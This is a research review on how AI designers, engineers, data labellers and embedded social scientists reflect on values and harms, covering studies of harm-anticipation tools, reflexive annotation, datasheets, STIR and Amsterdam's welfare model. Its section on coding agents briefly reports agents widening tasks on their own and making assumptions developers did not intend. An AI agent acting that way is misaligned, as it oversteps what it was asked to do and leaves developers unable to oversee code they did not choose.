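Reviewers in this study at least tied each harm to a particular choice, which a developer could then change. But the sessions ended with the review, so no developer revised a plan in response. The researchers had adapted the scenarios from well-known AI failures, so they could have checked whether reviewers predicted what actually went wrong. That would have been a better measure than the number of harms, since a long list can still leave out the harm that mattered most.

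### Whether AI should do some of the reflecting

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues deliberately kept AI out of their kit because they worry that designers who depend on it will let it make the most important judgements, such as which problems deserve attention and what harm a product might do. Wang and colleagues were more concerned that people struggle to imagine lives unlike their own. One of their participants admitted to starting from a very American point of view and never considering that a government might use an application to monitor people's phones. A language model can suggest such possibilities in seconds. Wu and colleagues take a middle position, using a language model to voice people's concerns but leaving reviewers to decide what counts as a harm.

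People did better on their own after using Farsight, which counts against the strongest version of the worry that AI suggestions replace people's own thinking. But that experiment compared an interactive tool with a long document, so the tool's convenience may explain some of the gain. The two versions of AI LEGO allow a closer comparison because they differ only in the simulated people. Eight of the 12 reviewers mainly credited the simulated people for the harms they found. The ratings offer less support, since harms found with and without this feature did not differ significantly in likelihood.

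In a companion study, designers did use AI. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to invent an AI product that would help other designers. Each chose one value from a list of ten and worked with an AI tool they already knew, such as ChatGPT, then discussed the experience in an interview.

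The researchers use the results to extend Schön's theory. In his example, the building site could "talk back" to Petra, but it did not interpret what she was trying to do. A language model does, so the designer has to judge its interpretation as well as its proposal. The researchers call this "reciprocal reflection-in-action". The designer puts a value into words for the AI, examines how the AI has interpreted it, and decides whether to accept, change or reject the result, moving between these activities in any order. Sixteen of the 18 found it hard to put their value into concrete terms, but the effort could clarify what they meant. One who had chosen creativity realised, after rewording the prompt several times, that they meant the ability to connect distant ideas.

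This departs only partly from Schön, because in his example the student, Petra, had her teacher, Quist, to interpret her drawings. The comparison also suggests a risk, since a student may defer to such a fluent teacher.

Thirteen of the 18 designers deferred to the AI in this way, accepting its suggestions too early because they seemed well informed and seemed to fit the designer's chosen value. One said afterwards that they had been "letting one AI define the possibilities for another". Efficiency was the most popular value, and many of the efficiency designs were similar, with automated workflows and help in prioritising tasks. One design meant to promote autonomy had no visible way for people to override the AI. The study can't show that AI caused any of this, because nobody worked without it, and people who have 20 minutes to design something from scratch often settle for the first decent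 idea even without AI.

The designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what would be right. For example, one felt that the AI's suggestions for user control offered only the appearance of choice, but couldn't explain exactly why. This is a reason to ask designers about harms as well as ideals. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues conclude that designers should use AI to generate ideas, then examine those ideas with tools that don't use AI. This stops short of keeping AI out, so it would let a designer use both the cards and Farsight. However, they made the kit themselves and offer it as an example of the tools they recommend.

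Farsight's examples used Google's PaLM 2 and AI LEGO ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, both now several generations old. Newer models would probably suggest more relevant harms, which strengthens the case for using them, but they would also sound more authoritative, which would make a poor suggestion harder to resist. A fair test would give two groups the same brief, one with AI suggestions and the other with only cards, and ask people the product would affect to judge the results.

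### When an agent writes the code

All these tools help people think about a system before they build it. Reflection-in-action also happens while they build it, and developers now hand much of the building work to AI agents, which plan a task, write the code and run it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to prepare applicants' employment histories for the hiring model, and the agent records every career break as a yes or no. A developer writing the code by hand would have to choose how to record the breaks, and might consider who would lose out. A developer who only checks that the agent's code runs may never learn that there was a choice. Writing the code by hand doesn't guarantee reflection, though. The data scientists at CarCorp did their own modelling and never explicitly debated the ethics of their cut-off.

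*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes agents making assumptions that the developer didn't intend or widening a task on their own. It adds that developers have to maintain their understanding of code they didn't write. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 72% of developers said that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. Developers could spend the saved effort thinking about the people affected, but these figures don't show whether they do.

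*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) describes four engineers at a software company in the Philippines who used an agent to write a script for copying data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid most attention while planning. Two looked away from the screen as the agent worked, and afterwards they mostly checked whether the output was right. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. The study covered only four people and a routine task, so it can't establish how common this is. It also measured attention to code, and an engineer who can't recall the number of functions may still have thought carefully about whom a system will affect.

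Even so, if people concentrate most during planning, that is a good time to ask them about values. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes the related argument that people will still have to tell machines what they want, even if agents write most of the code. Catalan and colleagues propose that agents sometimes slow down and make the engineer think. They cite earlier work on usability testing, in which people trusted the AI's suggestions more because they saw them only after analysing a video themselves.

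Before writing anything, a coding agent could likewise ask how the company wants to treat career breaks. It would first have to recognise that the question matters, but one participant in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) complained that agents carry out prompts "without thinking about other consequences".

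## Reflection while data are collected and labelled

The tools in the previous section are for people who plan or build a system. A model also learns from the workers who collect and label its data, and they rarely see the plan. Companies that make chatbots, for example, pay workers to judge which of two answers is better, then train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. This is a common method of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. The values come from the labellers' judgements, so it matters who the labellers are and what developers do when labellers disagree.

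### How a majority vote erases a reading

Suppose five people read a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, and mark it as fair or unfair. Four of them grew up speaking English and see nothing wrong. The fifth learned English as an adult, speaks it fluently, and marks the advertisement as unfair because she could do the job but can't apply. Developers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, so the dataset records only "fair", and a model trained on it gets no information about her objection or the reason for it.

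Averaging also hides disagreement. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), a group that gives four ratings of 4 and one of 1 has the same average, 3.4, as a group that gives three ratings of 3 and two of 4, although only the first group includes someone who objects strongly.

Hiring more labellers makes the problem worse. Suppose a fifth of all labellers would object to the language rule, and the developer picks an odd number *n* of labellers at random. The chance that the objectors win the vote is

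$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{\,n-k}$$

This is about 5.8% with five labellers and 0.4% with fifteen. If the objectors were making mistakes, this drop would be a good reason to pay for more votes. Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but it removes a minority's experience as efficiently as it removes errors.

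Some developers now keep each person's label and attach the person's age, gender or nationality. These records show who objected, but not whether any of those characteristics influenced the objection.

### Asking labellers how their lives affect their judgements

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried a method they call "reflexive annotating", in which labellers explain, as they judge a text, how their social position and experience affect the judgement. They recruited 30 workers through Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks, and later interviewed five of them for an hour each.

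The task had three steps:

1. Workers named their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
3. They rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that had affected their view, and wrote a short explanation.

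The researchers put many details in the texts for readers to notice. The job advertisement sought a "youthful" recent graduate who spoke native English to support a male-dominated executive team, and it encouraged women to apply because of their supposed talent for multitasking.

Many of the explanations included information that a demographic tag would miss. One Black woman connected her view of the job advertisement to her gender and her view of the skincare advertisement to her ethnicity. A dataset that only listed her gender and ethnicity wouldn't show which had shaped each view. Other workers relied on imagination. One man had never lost a job because an employer wanted a woman, but could easily picture how upset he would be.

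Other explanations were harder to use. One worker highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used it, which could be praise or criticism. Another wrote about people on low incomes but tagged the comment "gender". Two women responded to a line promising flawless skin. One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other felt it called her ugly. Neither that line nor the word "exclusive" is in the skincare advertisement in the paper's appendix, so the workers may have seen a different version.

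### Whether the labels changed

The clearest change of mind came from a worker who rated the job advertisement "very fair" but, while explaining her rating, wrote that requiring native speakers could exclude bilingual people with perfect English. The fifth labeller in the example above raised the same objection.

Arzberger and colleagues describe this as a worker revising her judgement, but she gave her rating before she reflected, and they report no second rating. A developer who kept only the labels would still have her rating of "very fair". The interview questions included one about whether people wanted to change their ratings, but the paper doesn't say how many did.

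The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether stating one's position changes a label. Anyone who rereads a text looking for unfair passages will probably find some they missed, whether or not they think about their identity. In a better test, one group would reread and explain, another would also reflect on their position, and both would then rate the texts again.

Arzberger and colleagues care less about changing labels than about having training data keep the reason for each judgement along with the rating. Developers could then trace where a judgement came from, notice objections that a vote would hide, and see whether people disagree because a text is ambiguous or because their life experiences differ. A model might eventually adapt to its users' values. The researchers didn't train a model on their data, but they cite earlier work in which models performed better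 when they learned from individual labellers' perspectives.

Even when labellers give their reasons, someone has to decide how much weight to give them. A developer could count the fifth labeller's vote for more because she knows how the language rule affects people, or for less because she has a personal stake. Her explanation could support either choice, and it could also be sincere but mistaken, as Lynch's objection to reflexivity would suggest.

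### What reflection costs the labeller

The task took 32 minutes on average and the researchers paid £9 an hour, which comes to £4.80 per person, or £2.40 for each text a person rated. At that rate, five ratings for each of 10,000 texts would cost £120,000. A longer job would cost less per text because workers would do the first two steps only once. It would still be slower than ordinary labelling, in which people often complete dozens of small tasks.

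The work also asked people to reveal a lot about themselves. One interviewee found it emotional to remember trying to fit in as a child. Another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. A third was uncomfortable until she was sure that Prolific wouldn't share her answers. Removing names gives only partial protection, because a combination of ethnicity, disability and personal history can identify someone.

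Some workers wrote very little; one person's whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to hold back rather than a misunderstanding. That is plausible, but a one-word answer looks the same whether the worker is protecting their privacy, confused or in a hurry.

They respond to the problem of cost by suggesting that developers could shorten the first two steps and save the full exercise for high-stakes or disputed material. They also want developers to protect workers' anonymity and recognise their emotional effort as work. This would help, but developers would have to know in advance which texts people dispute, and a vote of four to one can make a disputed text look settled.

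### The client chooses the categories

Workers on Prolific could add an identity category that was missing from the list. In commercial labelling, workers usually have less say. Miceli and two colleagues found in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) that clients and managers decided how labellers should interpret images.

A year later, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, asked whether better records could make this visible. They spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that collect and label images, and drew on 30 interviews with workers, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed young people living in slums, mostly on four-hour shifts at the minimum wage. The one in Sofia gave contract work to refugees from the Middle East and paid by the picture or annotation, so a contractor who stopped to question a category would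 not have been paid for that time.

One client asked the Sofia company for photographs of faces from five ethnic groups. The company's founder thought it very debatable whether five categories could cover the world's people, but the instructions went to the project managers and then to the workers, who collected the pictures. An intern who was assessing the company said it would keep more open records if customers demanded them, but that none had.

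Documentation can also be used against workers. In Buenos Aires, a checker recorded the percentage of right and wrong answers and who made each mistake, even if the team corrected it before the client noticed. Labellers in that position have good reason not to write down their doubts.

Miceli and colleagues therefore propose documenting the relationships behind a dataset as well as its contents. Following the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, they ask practitioners to examine their social position, the assumptions of their field, and their habit of treating themselves as outside observers of the data. Clients, managers and workers would do this together. On a conventional form, practitioners might record whether a dataset divides people by race. Miceli and colleagues would also have them record who chose the racial categories and whether a worker could have objected.

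Engineers mostly said that they had no time for documentation. An analyst in Buenos Aires said that it wasn't profitable to spend 20 hours documenting a job when the client had paid for only 80 hours. The researchers reply that good records preserve knowledge when staff leave, settle disputes with clients and help auditors find faults. They also warn that people can fill in a document without reflecting, so a law that required only the document might not lead to any reflection.

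### Whether a datasheet helps the next engineer

The best-known form for documenting data is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, partly to make dataset creators reflect on their work. A datasheet might also help people who receive the data later without having helped collect them. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Karen Boyd (2020) tested this second effect in an experiment for her doctorate.

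Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. She gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. Each engineer had about 25 minutes to plan while thinking aloud, followed by an interview that ended with a direct question about ethics.

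| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| After the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

64% of the engineers with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of the others. This is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time.

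The recordings are more persuasive than the percentages. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Another had joked about not caring about much of it, but began "to feel uncomfortable" after reading that no one had analysed the effects on the people photographed. The one person who never raised an issue hadn't opened the datasheet.

However, this datasheet was unusually candid. It said that the images came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to their use, so the experiment partly tested whether engineers notice a problem when a document describes it. Karen Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

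Engineers who noticed a problem considered different remedies. Four, all with datasheets, considered finding a different dataset. Two thought about darkening photographs of white people, though one of them decided this was probably a bad idea. The only engineer who considered stopping the project had no datasheet. The interviews also suggest that a direct question could prompt reflection with less work than a long document, since 22 of the 23 engineers could name an ethical issue by the time someone had asked them directly.

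### Questioning one's own dataset

Reflection has more effect when the person reflecting controls the data. The team described in *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) recorded its thoughts while building a dataset about dishes from around the world, and nine members wrote structured reflections four months after collection ended. In *Reflexive Data Curation*, by Arzberger, Lupetti and Giaccardi (2024), a designer used images of children's toys to train AI models. She treated the results as evidence of her own assumptions about gender and looked for any that clashed with her expectations.

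*QUINTA*, by Alicia E. Boyd (2025; not Karen Boyd), offers researchers a more systematic method. The name is short for Quantitative Intersectional Data, and the method draws on intersectionality, the study of how race, gender, class and other parts of a person's position combine. Researchers ask who is in the data, how their methods might add to inequality, and what their own relationship to the data is. They ask these questions at six stages: design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation.

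Boyd demonstrates the method on tweets about #MeToo, the movement against sexual violence that the activist Tarana Burke began in 2006 to support women of colour. The movement spread worldwide in October 2017 after a tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano, and earlier data studies focused mostly on Milano and Hollywood. At the design stage, Boyd asked herself what story she wanted to tell and decided to look for survivors whom those studies had missed.

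To collect tweets, Boyd started from Burke and Milano and followed the accounts that people mentioned, keeping those that had used the hashtag. She avoided a random sample because it would have favoured the most active users, but her method still left out anyone with no connection to that network. Cleaning removed more people, because she kept only tweets in English. She notes that this particularly silenced speakers of East Asian languages and probably some Spanish speakers in the United States, but she didn't find a way around it.

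She then built a network of hashtags and ran two clustering algorithms on it, since a small community might appear in only one of the results. The most important choice, made at the modelling stage, was which hashtags to delete. Analysts often delete the least connected ones to make the main groups clearer. Boyd did this in one version, and in the other she deleted the most connected hashtag, #metoo itself. The number of links fell from 83 to 65, and smaller conversations became visible, including #metooblackchurch, #metooqueer, #metoomuslim and #metoodisabled. The conventional version mainly showed topics that the media had already covered.

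At the interpretation stage, she asked who was still missing and found that Indigenous communities from the United States were absent. A researcher who hadn't asked might have presented the new clusters as the whole movement.

Reflection clearly accompanied a different analysis here, but it is less clear how much of the difference it caused. Every account in the sample had used #metoo, so the tag said little about how the accounts differed, and an analyst might have removed it for purely technical reasons. Deleting rare hashtags, however, almost guarantees that an analyst will miss small communities. The comparison shows that the findings depend heavily on what the analyst deletes, but not that researchers who use QUINTA generally make better choices, because Boyd designed the method and applied it herself. A hashtag also identifies a topic, not the people using it, so #metoomuslim doesn't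 prove that Muslim survivors were speaking.

Fish and Stark would also object that QUINTA doesn't require the people in the data to take part. Alicia Boyd replies that some teams lack the resources to involve them, and that researchers can still examine their own choices. She accepts that the process is slow and can lead to self-absorption, and that careless use could turn QUINTA into a "fig leaf".

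### Who can act on what they notice

Alicia Boyd could delete #metoo because it was her study. An engineer in a company may need permission to change a dataset, and a participant in Karen Boyd's experiment thought people should be able to speak up "without losing your job". Labellers have the least power. They may be the first to see that a category doesn't fit, but the client controls the categories and may never learn who the labellers are.

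Speaking from experience can also count against people. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes AI ethics workers who gain authority by presenting their work as objective and quantitative, while colleagues who speak from their own position find that others don't treat what they say as legitimate. In reflexive annotating, labellers make this kind of statement about their own position, and a developer who already distrusts such statements could use them as a reason to ignore the labels.

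Miceli and colleagues answer that this is why reflection should be collective. They argue that workers can raise concerns more easily and with less risk if records pass between the client and the labelling company. That depends on the client reading the records and being willing to change something. A contract could require the client to respond when labellers report that a category doesn't fit, and to pay them for the time spent reporting.

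## Social scientists inside engineering teams

Engineers usually have more power over a system than labellers do, but they often don't notice that they are making a choice. In socio-technical integration research (STIR), a method Erik Fisher created, a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory and asks the researchers about their decisions while they are making them. The method developed in nanotechnology and biology laboratories. There are few studies of software teams, and even fewer of teams that build AI.

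### Four questions about one decision

A US law prompted the method. It called for nanotechnology research to incorporate ethical, legal and environmental concerns during development, to "influence the direction" of the work. Fisher pointed out in *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research* that there was no clear precedent for this.

Fisher's method is to examine one decision at a time. A visiting scholar typically spends twelve weeks in the laboratory, watching the work and meeting researchers regularly to fill in a four-part grid. Suppose the scholar joins the company building a hiring model. A data scientist there has found that some past employees have no full-year sales figure because they left within three months.

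| Part of the grid | What the visitor might ask | What the data scientist might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What are you deciding? | What to do with people who left early |
| Considerations | What is influencing you? | The deadline is Friday, and the software drops incomplete records by default |
| Alternatives | What would somebody else do? | Estimate a full year's sales, or find out why they left |
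| Outcomes | What would follow? | If I drop them, the model learns nothing from anyone who quit over a bad territory |

The visitor asks questions but doesn't give advice. STIR assumes that engineers can already think about values but need an occasion to do it. The visitor's questions prompt reflection, as surprise does in Schön's theory.

Fisher calls the changes that may follow "midstream modulation". The midstream is the research and development phase, after funders have set the goals and before people use the product. A modulation is a small change of course. It can pass through three stages, though many conversations stop at the second. In *de facto* modulation, something outside the technical problem influences a decision without anyone noticing, as when the data scientist drops the records because the software does so by default. In *reflexive* modulation, she notices this influence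 and sees that she could decide differently. In *deliberate* modulation, she acts on what she has noticed, perhaps by asking the personnel department why people left.

### A catalyst in a nanotechnology laboratory

*Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory*, an early study by Fisher and Mahajan, followed three graduate engineers for twelve weeks. Fisher, the "embedded humanist", tried to make the engineers aware that they could decide differently, but did not push them towards any particular decision. The engineers became aware of this, and one altered several decisions as a result.

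In one case, Fisher and an engineer were talking through the research process when they realised that a different chemical catalyst could reduce possible harm to the environment and make the work safer. Fisher could hardly have suggested this alone because he didn't know the chemistry, and the engineer, who did, had not been considering the catalyst's effects on safety or the environment.

Fisher (2007) wrote in *Ethnographic invention* that few empirical studies at the time had shown that more reflexive scientists work differently, so even one changed decision was worth reporting. However, the catalyst was an easy case because nobody had to give anything up. Fisher and Mahajan found that the conversations added value to the research without delaying it. The hiring company would face a harder choice if a fairer target meant buying new data or missing a launch. The study also had no comparison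 group, and the person who asked the questions helped judge whether they had worked.

### Changes in what researchers say

Fisher later directed a larger programme, described in *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), in which ten doctoral students were each to study two laboratories in similar fields but different places. The students were often told at first that there was nothing to discuss. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later finished the exercise and said, "I guess this really is a decision!" In another laboratory, a researcher who had denied that his work involved politics looked at his own diagram of the project and began pointing to places where it did.

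These remarks are good evidence of the reflexive stage, but people can describe their work differently without changing how they do it. The remarks also come from an annual report on a US National Science Foundation grant, and the report's writers had good reason to choose encouraging examples.

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, studied two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States. He found first-order learning, in which researchers improve their work within their existing goals and values, and second-order learning, in which they question those goals and values. For example, a data scientist building a hiring model does first-order learning when she finds a better way to treat early leavers, and second-order learning when she asks whether sales figures should define a good employee at all. Second-order learning is harder and probably matters more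 to the applicants.

The visiting social scientists had to learn a lot. One took a graduate physics course and met its instructor every week. Conley, who knew almost nothing about genetics, learned to run laboratory experiments well enough to win her hosts' trust. Fisher and Guston concede that the work can be stressful.

### The few studies of software and AI

STIR (2022) reports more than 80 studies worldwide on its seminar page. That year's seminar programme included papers on nanotechnology, biotechnology, energy and medical technology, but no title mentioned AI. Research in companies was also slow to start. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that few people had tried midstream modulation in industry.

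Social scientists may need a different schedule when they work with software teams. A data scientist can try several ways of handling incomplete records in an afternoon, and a coding agent may pick one in seconds. A social scientist who visits once a week would miss most of these decisions unless the team logged them.

One exception is a British collaboration on a system to help people moderate misinformation on social media. *‘We have opened a can of worms’* (2024) describes how social scientists and data scientists met regularly over about eight months while the data scientists developed their models. Together they asked what harm automatic detection might do and how to prevent it. The social scientists came from a tradition that studies how people construct facts, which fit awkwardly with a project about telling true from false. If they pressed the point too far, they risked sounding as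 if no claim were better than another. They wanted their criticism to improve the project without causing endless debate.

The collaboration began after the technical project had its funding, and ran independently of that project's deadlines and deliverables. This gave people room to talk, but it also let the data scientists meet every target without acting on the discussions. The paper's lessons are about method, such as criticising one's own discipline as well as the other and writing papers together. They are more useful for setting up a similar team than for judging whether the detector improved.

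A much larger programme used workshops. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, thought long visits might be impractical in a company. Between 2019 and 2025, they and their colleagues ran over 70 workshops for teams at Google, each lasting one or two days, with about 1,000 participants in all. The facilitators wrote a story set in the future about the team's technology, and participants played users, regulators or people trying to misuse it. The team then discussed which values were at stake and drafted commitments for its project plan.

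The workshops ran into ordinary problems. In one, a facilitator made a mistake about the system's architecture, and several engineers visibly lost interest until a colleague with more technical knowledge corrected the mistake. In another, a senior manager posted his opinions in the shared chat during time set aside for private reflection. The facilitators began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged him. Some participants willingly discussed a problem but then assigned it to someone else, with remarks such as "that's a policy decision".

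Lange and colleagues report that teams kept returning to commitments they had written into their project plans, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. However, in one of their examples, a corporate reorganisation changed a project soon after its workshop, and the team shelved its formal commitments. A presentation and an internal website survived and interested neighbouring teams. Project plans may therefore be a good place for commitments only while the project lasts.

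All the teams had volunteered, and nobody formally measured what they did after the workshops. The facilitators worked for the same company as the participants and were assessing their own programme. Lange and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their conclusions as hypotheses. But the workshops failed often enough with willing teams to suggest that unwilling teams would be much harder to work with.

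### Researchers who question each other

A team might not need a visiting social scientist if the benefit comes mainly from the questions. STIR researchers tested this with "reflexive practitioner dialogues", in which two people from the same field use the question grid on each other. They ran two online workshops in 2020 with 25 participants. In each pair, one person spent 20 minutes asking about a decision the other was facing, and then they swapped roles.

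The participants were scientists who study meditation, not engineers building products. They used methods from neuroscience, psychology and clinical research, and many of them also meditated. The researchers later published a table of 19 dialogues. By their own coding, seven led to some practical change, eight changed only how the person saw the decision, and four had neither effect.

Many of the decisions were about the participants' own lives. Five dialogues began with the question of which career to pursue. One participant was deciding between statistical work and a glass of wine that evening, and chose both. Another dropped an ambitious plan for a conference talk with several speakers and settled on one speaker. These results show that colleagues can help each other think without a social scientist in the conversation. They are much weaker evidence about whether two data scientists would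 notice a harm to job applicants, who aren't in the room and whose interests may conflict with the data scientists' own.

The researchers identified five things that helped. Two of these, careful listening and filling in the grid together, were already part of STIR. The other three emerged from the dialogues.

- **Adding to the questions.** One person changed "What would somebody else do?" to "What would an older version of yourself do?" His partner had been choosing between a large grant and a small one, and realised that he had time to apply for both.
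- **Recognising a shared situation.** Partners who both struggled to combine science with meditation could speak more freely, because neither had to explain the problem.
- **Paying attention to feelings.** One participant thought that three topics for a presentation were equally good until her partner said that she looked more excited about one of them. She presented that one.

The second condition could be a weakness in an AI team, because two people in the same position may share an assumption that neither thinks to question. The researchers recognise this risk, and also the risk that a dialogue makes someone feel better about a decision without improving it. Social scientists had also designed the questions and introduced them at the workshops, so they were absent only from the dialogues themselves.

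### Values levers in a mobile-sensing laboratory

Unlike Fisher, Katie Shilton openly argued for particular values. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) draws on two years of fieldwork at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, which built software that collected data through people's phones. One of its applications recorded a person's location every 30 seconds to estimate their carbon footprint and exposure to air pollution. The laboratory had hired Shilton to work on privacy with a team of about thirty. She spent at least ten hours a week there and interviewed 27 people.

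She wanted the designers to collect only what they needed, make the system understandable to users and leave them in control of their data. She also looked for parts of the normal work that led people to discuss such values. She first called these "interventions" and later "values levers", the term she used in *Finding Values Levers* (2013), a talk about this laboratory and a second project.

Self-testing was one way to get designers to think about values. Designers routinely tried unfinished software on themselves to find bugs, which made them the people being observed. One student ran a colleague's location-tracking application for a week or two. The colleague joked that the student never went anywhere, and the student began to feel watched and to want to go out more. Another developer, who had not cared much about privacy, tested a health application and wrote to the team that its survey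 questions had shown "how critical privacy is".

Another lever was having statisticians at the weekly meetings. The computer science students concentrated on algorithms and storage, and Shilton often got unclear answers when she asked who was responsible for a project's data. The statisticians kept asking about the data because they had to analyse them. Their questions led to discussions about how to represent, share and protect people's information, although the statisticians had not come to talk about ethics.

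The laboratory's early systems sent data straight from a person's phone to its servers. During this period, the team began building a Personal Data Vault, online storage where people could keep and examine their own data before deciding what to share. The laboratory also began requiring students who wanted phones for a new study to write consent forms and consider letting users check and delete their data.

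Shilton can't attribute each change to a single cause, because self-testing, the statisticians, her own arguments and sympathetic laboratory leaders all encouraged the same changes. The vault was still under development when she wrote, so it was evidence of what the team intended rather than of how well it protected anyone. Still, a storage system is a more substantial result than a change in how people talk.

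The university's ethics board had formal authority, whereas the statisticians took part in meetings and understood the system. The board's approval was compulsory, but students often left the forms to an administrator. One student was amazed that the board had approved an especially invasive project and objected only that the team had not kept a form in a locked cabinet.

Being part of the team put Shilton at risk of compromising her principles. She once surprised herself by suggesting that a health project track people's location continuously, although she believed in collecting as little data as possible. She thought such flexibility made colleagues less likely to see her as a nag. She also relied on her dissertation committee, mostly social scientists, to keep her from giving up too much. A company that hires an ethicist could create a similar check by having the ethicist report to someone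 outside the product team.

Practitioners also create values levers without a researcher's help. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people at 10 organisations who built or oversaw AI products, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy advisers. They identified ten values levers, which could also reduce conflict over values. Interviewees needed these levers because top-down rules and bottom-up initiatives both put extra burdens on staff, especially when values conflicted.

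The interviews are useful evidence that the idea applies outside a university laboratory. But a recruitment agency had looked for people who already worked on responsible AI, and the interviews recorded their own accounts of their work. Shilton could watch a design meeting and see who changed their mind, which a one-hour interview doesn't allow.

### Reflection inside the programming tools

When a visiting social scientist leaves, the team may stop asking the questions they raised. In *From critical technical practice to reflexive data science*, Hirsbrunner, Tebbe and Müller-Birn (2022), working in Berlin, tried to make reflection a more lasting part of the work. They started from Agre's critical technical practice, in which people question the ideas behind a technology while building it, and applied it to machine learning. They combined it with Jörg Niewöhner's approach, "co-laboration",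 and treated friction between disciplines as something to learn from.

Three practices came out of their work together: negotiating what could be compared with what, shifting attention between different parts of the context, and challenging how the model distinguished similar things from different ones. The hiring model raises the same issues, since two salespeople with identical figures look alike in the data even if one had a much better territory. Someone has to decide whether the comparison is fair, and the model can't do this if nobody has recorded the territory.

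Hirsbrunner and colleagues also repurposed software development environments, the programs in which people write, run and share code, to support this kind of reflection. For the hiring model, the simplest version might be a note with the question "Why did these people leave?" beside the line of code that deletes early leavers. Colleagues would see it whenever they opened the file, and an auditor could later check whether anyone had answered. Applicants never see the code, so the note would do nothing for them unless someone also brought them the question.

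They call the wider method "reflexive data science". It has four parts: arranging meetings where people can dispute the work, connecting tools and other devices that keep reflection going, agreeing on which concerns are pressing, and designing for reflection. The method comes from their own collaboration, so another team would need to try it to show how much it depends on the people involved.

### What it costs and how to test it

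Ten hours a week for two years is about 1,000 hours, a lot to spend on one laboratory. Shilton stayed that long mainly for her research and began to have influence within a month or two. She thinks advocates could come for months instead of years, provided they spend enough time with the team. Workshops take less of the scholar's time but more of the engineers'. Google's workshops averaged about 14 participants, so each workshop took 14 to 28 working days of staff time. By comparison, two colleagues who take turns with the grid spend 40 minutes each.

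Research grants paid for much of the work in laboratories, including Shilton's, so hosts could accept a visitor without paying the full cost. A company would have to decide whether the results justify the expense. Most of these studies don't provide enough evidence to decide, because the hosts were willing, the groups were small, and the people who tried to influence a team usually also judged whether they had succeeded.

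Google's workshops could have provided a better test. The company could have made half of the volunteer teams, chosen at random, wait six months for their workshop. People who didn't know which teams had gone first could then have compared the project plans and looked for decisions that had changed. This would have separated the workshop's effect from the enthusiasm of the people who signed up, although the results wouldn't apply to unwilling teams because all of the teams had volunteered.

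## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for city staff to investigate. Unlike most of the systems built by teams that worked with social scientists, it could cause someone to lose their income. The city worked on it for about four years, followed most of the published advice on responsible AI, and gave journalists its code and documents when they asked. It abandoned the project after a pilot on real applicants. Amsterdam should have had a good chance of succeeding if careful development were enough to make such a model fair.

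### Why the city wanted a model

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the whole government resigned. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amnesty International (2023) counts the tax authority's discriminatory algorithm among the causes of the scandal.

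In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The judges found that the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains. Amsterdam had used its own "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

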